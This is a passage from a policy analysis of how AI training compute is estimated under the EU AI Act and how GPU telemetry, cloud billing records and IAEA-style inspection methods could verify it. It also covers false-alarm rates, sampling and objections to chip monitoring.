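The last factor in the guidelines' formula is "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", which the guidelines do not define. The formula needs FLOP utilisation. If a provider entered 95% from NVIDIA's time-based GPU utilisation counter when FLOP utilisation was 40%, it would report more than twice the true total. This mistake would at least lead to too many notifications rather than too few.

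The architecture-based method requires no information about the chips. For an ordinary large language model, the approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another uses the hardware-based method for a 1-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the 21% utilisation in the *Beam* report, the same GPU-hours would give 2.8 × 10^23.

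Both methods count every operation equally, whatever its number format, so regulators don't have to decide how many 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation. But anyone using the hardware-based method still has to know which format the run used, because the chip's peak speed depends on it.

### Utilisation causes most of the error

The European Commission accepts any method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Utilisation almost entirely determines how hard the 30% margin is to meet.

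Suppose a provider knows the number of chips to within 2%, the hours to within 5% and utilisation to within 25%, and knows the peak speed exactly. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 5² + 25²) = √654 ≈ 26%

Utilisation contributes 625 of the 654. Perfect records of chips and hours would reduce the total error only from 26% to 25%, while knowing utilisation to within 10% would reduce it to 11%. A 25% error in utilisation is realistic for someone without measurements who assumes 40% when the true value could be anywhere in Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%.

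The Commission does not specify how confident a provider must be that its estimate is within the margin. If each error is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the chances of being within the margin are roughly as follows.

| Error in utilisation | Error in the total | Chance that the total is within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 54% |
| 25% | 26% | 76% |
| 15% | 16% | 94% |
| 10% | 11% | 99% |

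A provider that assumes a typical utilisation would therefore miss the margin about one time in four, but it would nearly always meet the margin if it measured utilisation to within 15%.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are unintentional. A provider that wanted a low total could choose the lowest defensible value for each factor, which would give 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 70% of the true total. It could report a run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations as 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and still justify each factor on its own.

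Even an honest estimate can leave it unclear whether the true total exceeds the legal threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 with a margin of 30%, the true total may be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so this provider would not have to notify unless later monitoring raised the figure.

### Which work counts?

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. (For the 10^23 criterion, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights counts.)

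The Commission counts fine-tuning by the original provider, even after the model has gone on sale, because it treats all later development by that provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. By contrast, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model generates, if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes data they discard, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. This exception to the rule that serving does not count is difficult to verify, because generating training data and generating answers for customers are the same activity on a GPU.

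Failed work mostly does not count. The Commission excludes failed experiments in generating data and exploratory research that only taught the developers something. It does not mention a main training run that crashes and resumes from an earlier saved copy of the model. The steps lost in the crash did not contribute to the finished model, so a provider could probably leave them out, even though the chips performed them.

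Companies can also combine existing models by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation. The training compute of every original model then counts towards the combined model's total. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would become one model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. The GPUs would show almost no activity when the total crossed the threshold, so only records of where the weights came from could reveal that it had.

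A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. It accepts that few modifications reach the limit today. Three unrelated companies could each add 30% of the original training compute in turn without any of them exceeding the limit.

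### Telemetry measures more than the law counts

The Commission also excludes recomputation. In the terms of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the law counts "model FLOP", which include only unique operations, while chip measurements give "hardware FLOP", which also include repeated ones.

A run that recomputes the whole forward pass performs eight operations per weight for each token instead of the usual six, so the hardware count is a third higher than the legal count. If the provider reported the hardware count, the error would be 25% of the reported figure. Estimating the hardware count from the tensor-activity counter can add to this error. In NVIDIA's A100 example, the estimate was 15% too high. Together, these errors would make the reported figure 53% higher than the legal count. That is an error of 35% of the reported figure, which is outside the Commission's margin.

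*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties to a treaty could estimate hardware operations from measurements and limit how many a developer may perform for each model operation it declares.

Much depends on such adjustments. Suppose, for example, that reliable telemetry shows a developer's chips performed 2 × 10^25 operations in three months.

| Work to subtract | Operations subtracted | Operations left |
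|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Exploratory runs and evaluations | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Recomputation in the main run | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |

The chips did twice the threshold amount of work, but the legal total is below the threshold. Even with perfect telemetry, that total would depend on how the developer had labelled each job. A classifier might confirm that the first item was not training, but it could not distinguish an exploratory run from one that contributed to the product, because both are training.

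### The case for a broader count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that narrow definitions of what counts encourage developers to understate the resources used to build a model. They propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including recomputation and discarded branches of development.

Their main concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model had a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. The figure left out the compute for R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3.

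Casper and colleagues credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final version excludes it. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^25 operations, uses 10^24 to generate private data with it, and trains a smaller model on the data with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24 under the Commission's rules, but would be 2.6 × 10^25 if the teacher's training counted. The AI Act would cover the teacher in its own right if the developer put it on the EU market, but a developer that kept it for internal use might avoid the threshold altogether.

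Casper and colleagues allow two main exemptions. One is that developers would not have to count the compute behind open resources they obtained for free, since the records are often poor and anyone else could use the same resources. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released recently, for example in the previous six months, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model just to remove it from the total.

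The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. If this work counted, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to skip it. Telemetry cannot show whether a job qualifies, because teaching a model to refuse requests and teaching it to write better code can involve the same operations. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check.

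They also want a separate threshold for cost. If the only threshold were for compute, a developer could stay under it by paying people to write data, which is expensive but takes no compute. If the only threshold were for cost, the developer could generate the data with a model instead, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Cost records also help when a developer buys answers from another company's model. The developer has an invoice but may not know how many operations the work took, because it ran on someone else's GPUs.

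Finally, each developer would submit a report listing every activity, its purpose, the compute calculation and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. Telemetry would be more useful alongside this report than alongside a single total, because an auditor could compare each listed activity with the readings from the chips that ran it and look for chip activity missing from the list.

The broader count is easier to verify from measurements because it relies less on the developer's labels to decide which compute to exclude. But it also means a developer could cross the threshold by running many failed experiments, without producing a more capable model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that any definition will leave grey areas, particularly for basic research that contributes to several models.

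### Records held by cloud providers

When a developer rents its chips, a regulator could check the number of chips and the hours from the cloud provider's billing records instead of relying on the developer. Heim and colleagues found that providers already keep these records. The regulator could work out the peak speed from the chip model if the number format is known. Utilisation is again the hardest part to check, unless the provider also keeps counter readings.

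Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 as a case study. Under the order, the US government was beginning to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending these records to domestic customers who used compute on that scale. They also thought providers could probably distinguish training from serving with the data they already have. To check which data a customer trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, providers would need access to the customer's code and data.

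One provider's records are much less useful if the customer divides its work. A developer that needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations could buy 4 × 10^24 from each of three providers, and none of them would see a total above the threshold. Splitting a single training run this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but splitting a project by stage is easy because the developer only has to move files between providers. It could generate synthetic data with one, do the main training with another and fine-tune with a third.

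A regulator could add the records together, but it would have to recognise the same customer behind different subsidiaries and accounts. The sum would be an upper limit on the whole project's compute only if it included every provider's records, including those for chips that the developer owns. A provider in a country without such rules might not supply any records, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

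### Do the rules ask for telemetry?

None of the EU and US rules described here requires a developer to submit telemetry, and the EU explicitly accepts an estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the three jurisdictions it compares also rely on self-reported figures. None had set up an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs.

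The AI Act requires providers to document a model's training time and its known or estimated energy consumption. A metered energy figure could serve as a rough check on the compute total. But a provider that does not know the energy consumption may calculate it from the compute it used, and the two figures would then agree even if the compute total was wrong.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss how a regulator might verify declared and undeclared runs. The options include protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large clusters and checking whether different ways of measuring the same run agree.

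The Commission's two methods allow a simple check of this kind. Suppose a provider declares a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If billing records show 20,000 chips in use for 20 days, the chips could have performed at most 3.5 × 10^25 operations, so the declaration implies a FLOP utilisation of 28%, which is plausible. If the records show 60 days, the implied utilisation is 9%. The run may have been inefficient, the chips may have spent most of the time on other work, or the model may have trained on more tokens than the provider declared. Tensor-activity readings would help distinguish these explanations. An average of 9% would support the declaration. An average of 28% over the 60 days would mean about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, and the provider would have to explain what two-thirds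 of them were for.

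## What would a regulator need before acting on this evidence?

If an auditor's readings show three times as many operations as a provider declared, the auditor has good reason to ask questions, but a regulator needs more evidence to fine the provider. The provider could object that the instrument was wrong, that some of the work belonged to another customer, or that nobody has tested the method on its model of GPU, and the regulator needs an answer to each objection. The regulator also needs readings that the provider can hand over without revealing trade secrets.

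### Seven tests for a reading

The evidence must include a quantity with an error range, in the unit that the rule uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, treats a measurement as complete only if it comes with a statement of its uncertainty, according to its glossary of inspection terms (IAEA, 2022). A reading of 2.9 × 10^25 operations, give or take 15%, shows that the total exceeded a threshold of 10^25, because the lower end of the range is about 2.5 × 10^25. A reading of 1.1 × 10^25 with the same margin does not show this, because the true total could be below the threshold. Taking more readings reduces random errors but not constant ones, such as that of a GPU's power sensor.

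The regulator must also be able to attribute the operations to a particular company and training run. Suppose a cloud provider's records show that one customer had exclusive use of 2,000 identified chips for six weeks and used them for a single run. Readings from those chips could be attributed to that customer and run. Readings from a power meter for a building that three companies share could not, however accurate the meter. Readings from too few chips can also be inadequate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that trustworthy output from one chip may not be enough for an auditor to determine whether a company's combined activity breaks a rule.

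A regulator needs readings from every chip to show that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, but readings from some of the chips can be enough to show that it exceeded one. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips and the regulator has readings from 15,000 of them. If those readings add up to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the run passed 10^25 whatever the other chips did. If they add up to 8 × 10^24, the other 5,000 chips could have taken the run past 10^25. The IAEA faced a similar problem with nuclear material. It used to focus mainly on sites that states had declared, and then discovered undeclared material and activities elsewhere in some of those states. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement that helps inspectors check that a declaration is complete as well as correct.

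A regulator needs evidence that is protected against tampering, even when the numbers are right. A log file from the operator's own server does not meet this requirement if the regulator cannot show that nobody altered it. A current probe does if the verifier owns it, its seal is unbroken, it signs its readings, and it has kept a continuous record of its own condition. IAEA equipment sends such records regularly so that inspectors learn of a fault or interference in time to act. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters to existing AI hardware, but notes that they could not reveal what the chips were computing.

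The regulator then needs to know how often the method is wrong on the hardware in question. The IAEA estimates measurement errors separately for each facility, category of material and measuring method, often from past differences between operators' and inspectors' figures. Nobody has comparable statistics for GPUs, and the little evidence available suggests error rates vary. On the same GPU and with the same threshold, the detector that Kimpson fitted to declared work flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. The regulator could therefore rely on an error rate from several weeks of permitted work on many chips of the same model running the same software, but not on a rate from one day on one chip at another site.

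Another party must be able to repeat the analysis. Kimpson's study meets this requirement because he published his recordings and code. The H100 matrix puzzle does not, because two experiments with nominally the same settings gave average times that differed by 71%. Repeating the measurement is harder, because a finished calculation can't be measured again the way an inspector can reweigh a cylinder of uranium. The nearest substitute is to have two independent instruments record the same chips at the same time, and to keep the raw recordings.

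Keeping those recordings makes it harder to meet the last requirement, confidentiality. Detailed recordings of a GPU's current can expose a model's structure, so streaming them to a foreign regulator fails this requirement. A meter that releases only a daily total and keeps the raw data in a sealed store on site meets it, provided that agreed experts can open the store in a dispute. Nuclear inspections use a similar compromise called managed access, which lets a state ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still do what they need to reach a credible conclusion.

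### The false-alarm problem

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm while one GPU idled for 8.35 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would raise about 1,200 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the regulator would need about 1,200 investigators working at all times.

One alarm is also too little data to establish the rate. Kimpson gives an upper 95% limit of 0.6 alarms an hour, which would mean 6,000 across the fleet. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of about 60. These figures cover only idle GPUs, and busy ones could have a different rate.

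Real violations would be hard to find among so many false alarms. If 10 of the 10,000 GPUs were secretly training a model and the monitor flagged all of them within an hour, fewer than 1% of that hour's alarms would be genuine.

The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of its statistical tests at a small value, such as 1%. That would be far too high here, because a monitor that scores 10,000 GPUs once a second makes 864 million comparisons a day, and 1% of those is 8.6 million. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm a day would mean each GPU could raise only one about every 27 years. A regulator could be about 95% confident that the rate was this low if 10,000 GPUs ran only permitted work for three days without a false alarm, as long as alarms on different GPUs are independent.

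Kimpson's monitor already requires three flagged windows out of five. He also tried rules from two out of three to five out of five, and all of them caught every hidden episode, with at most four alarms during idling. The limited benefit of requiring repeated flags is unsurprising, because consecutive 5-second windows start one second apart and share four seconds of data.

Waiting longer before investigating should work better. The verifier could investigate a GPU only if it raises an alarm in at least 12 of the 24 hours in a day. If false alarms occur independently at Kimpson's rate, about one GPU a month in a fleet of 10,000 would meet this threshold by chance. A GPU that trained all day would still meet it, but one that trained for six hours a day usually would not. The rule also fails to filter out persistent faults, such as a badly fitted probe that causes alarms all day.

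Large training runs use many GPUs at once, so a verifier can pool evidence across chips by counting how many are in alarm at the same moment. Kimpson's one idle alarm lasted at most about 15 seconds. If that is typical, about five of the 10,000 GPUs would be falsely in alarm at any moment. False alarms alone would almost never bring the count to 30, but a hidden run on 100 GPUs would push it past 30 almost immediately.

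This calculation again assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not hold in a data centre, where thousands of GPUs can start the same job together or receive the same software update. In Kimpson's recordings of text generation, every window that the detector flagged was the first of its run, so start-ups seem to trigger the detector. His alarm rule ignored those single windows on the test day, but he monitored only one GPU. Pooling would also miss a run on fewer GPUs than the limit.

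**Random inspection.** Instead of watching every chip, the verifier can examine a random sample closely. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. The IAEA commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. For 10,000 GPUs, the formula gives these sample sizes:

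| GPUs in the hidden run | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| 100 | 23 | 70 | 228 |
| 10 | 221 | 670 | 2,057 |

Watching 228 GPUs would cause about 27 false alarms an hour instead of 1,200, but the verifier would still need one of the other methods. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation on a chip they examine, and that the hidden work stays on the same GPUs. A job can move between GPUs much faster than uranium can move between buildings, so the verifier would have to check the whole sample at once and without warning.

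A regulator could adapt the IAEA's procedures for nuclear fuel factories, where operators send their operating data to a secure electronic mailbox, for example daily. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the data with what they find. An AI operator could likewise file its list of jobs and chips before learning which chips the verifier will check.

The IAEA also inspects several sites at once so that operators cannot move material between them and have it counted twice. Similarly, a verifier could send memory tests to all of a company's declared GPUs simultaneously. An undeclared GPU could then stand in for one declared GPU, but it would not have enough memory to stand in for many.

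### From an anomaly to a breach

The IAEA distinguishes between inconsistencies and violations. When an operator's records conflict with each other or with what inspectors observe, that is a discrepancy, and the inspectors look for an innocent explanation. A discrepancy that involves a significant difference in the amount of material counts as a possible anomaly. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. If the state's explanations and routine inspections do not resolve the matter, the IAEA can seek a special inspection with wider access. Non-compliance is a separate finding that the state has violated its obligations.

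Kimpson would treat an alarm from his monitor the same way, because the operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a legitimate reason to depart from it. Under the IAEA's definition, restricted access and evidence of tampering can also be anomalies. Missing telemetry could likewise justify an inquiry, although honest operators also have gaps in their logs.

In nuclear accounting, inspectors compare the material in the accounts with the material they measure, then test whether measurement error could explain the difference. A careful operator might therefore avoid detection by taking less material than the usual measurement error.

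An operator could hide a large amount of compute within the verifier's margin of error. A fleet of 20,000 chips at 40% FLOP utilisation performs about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Suppose the verifier's measurement has a standard error of 10% and it investigates only differences of more than two standard errors. The operator could then leave about 1.2 × 10^25 operations unreported without prompting an inquiry, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

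### How much proof does each use need?

The standard of proof should depend on what happens if the reading is wrong. The table suggests what would be reasonable for five uses.

| Use | Who must convince whom | Evidence that could be enough | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own accounts | The company must convince its auditor | Its own counters and job records, with an error range | It has to correct a report |
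| Screening by a cloud provider | The provider needs a reason to ask questions | Counters that the provider reads itself, and a pattern that lasts for days | An honest customer has to answer questions |
| A licence condition | The operator must convince the licensing body | Protected meters, a full list of chips and an explanation for every gap | An honest operator may lose its licence |
| A penalty | The regulator must convince a court | Readings that pass all seven tests, supported by documents or witnesses | An innocent company pays a fine |
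| A treaty inspection | Each state must convince the other | Instruments that both have examined and results that both can reproduce | A false accusation may destroy the agreement |

Cloud screening is the easiest place to start, because an alarm only has to justify asking a question. A licence also makes the regulator's task easier, because the operator has to demonstrate compliance and missing data count against the operator.

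The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposed system that combines the two. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The board says this could support a licensing system and considers it technically feasible. The initial check would not need telemetry, but telemetry collected later could show whether the customer's use matched its notification.

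In a penalty case, telemetry would be most useful as support for other evidence. A court is more likely to believe a reading of 2.9 × 10^25 operations if internal emails discuss a run of that size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human audits and whistleblower protection alongside technical methods, and either could help provide that other evidence.

As of October 2026, no regulator, auditor or treaty body appears to have publicly used GPU telemetry as evidence of how a company used its AI compute. The closest precedent may be the IAEA's monitoring of nuclear research reactors. Its instruments measure the coolant's temperature and flow, which give the reactor's heat output. Inspectors use this to judge whether the reactor might have produced substantial amounts of undeclared fissile material. But a GPU's electricity use is a much weaker guide to how much arithmetic it did than a reactor's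 heat output is to how much fission took place, because the energy per operation on one GPU can vary more than tenfold with the number format alone.

### Objections to monitoring

AI companies worry that monitoring would expose trade secrets about how they build their models. O'Gara and colleagues take this concern seriously, and add that even the fear of leaks could make developers race faster to stay ahead. They propose that chips disclose only narrowly specified data, with the owner's knowledge and consent. This is a good answer for most companies, because a daily total of operations reveals little about a model's design. It is less reassuring for governments and armed forces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

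**Security.** Any channel that carries readings out of a data centre could also give attackers a way in, and many leading AI developers are trying to isolate their most sensitive systems from outside networks. An external probe avoids part of this risk because it needs no data connection to the GPU. The collected readings would still need protection. O'Gara and colleagues note that a monitoring agency would become a target, particularly if it could disable chips.

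**Remote control.** On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2025). It also said US experts had disclosed that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature (Xinhua, 2025). The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (TRT World, 2025). An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Associated Press, carried by Fortune, 2025).

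The regulator's stated grounds do not show that the H20 contains a backdoor, but a buyer cannot confirm NVIDIA's denial just by using the chip. The wider fear also has some basis, because proposals to measure chip use often appear alongside proposals to control it. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, discuss secure meters in the same report as chips that would stop working without a valid licence.

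An instrument that only measures cannot switch a chip off, so the best way to reassure buyers is to keep measurement separate from any shut-off function and let them check that it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of any monitoring mechanism and requiring several countries to approve each update. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several countries would need to audit the hardware and software together to build confidence that there are no backdoors. External meters may be easier to accept than new functions inside a chip, since both sides can take a meter apart.

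O'Gara and colleagues expect that major changes to chip design could take several years to reach production, while companies keep installing chips without them. They therefore favour methods that also work with existing chips. Because AI chips are already so expensive, the extra parts might add only a small percentage to the price. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts expect hardware that rival states could rely on to be in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

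Interruptions could cost more than the equipment. Some proposed enclosures would disable a chip or erase its keys if they detected tampering. If each enclosure did this by mistake only once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose nearly three a day. Enclosures can also stop engineers from repairing faulty chips. An external meter that only reports possible tampering would avoid most of these problems.

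A government could use monitoring to watch or obstruct lawful work. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses prevented its widespread adoption. To avoid similar problems, they propose monitoring only the most powerful AI hardware. By one estimate they cite, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They also call for legal limits on who can see the data, court review, and a reassessment of the rules at least once a year.

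These safeguards are more convincing for a meter that counts operations than for a system that inspects a chip's memory, because a count reveals almost nothing about the people who use a model, while memory may contain their conversations. A government that ignores its own laws would ignore these limits too. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that such governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, and that it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add.
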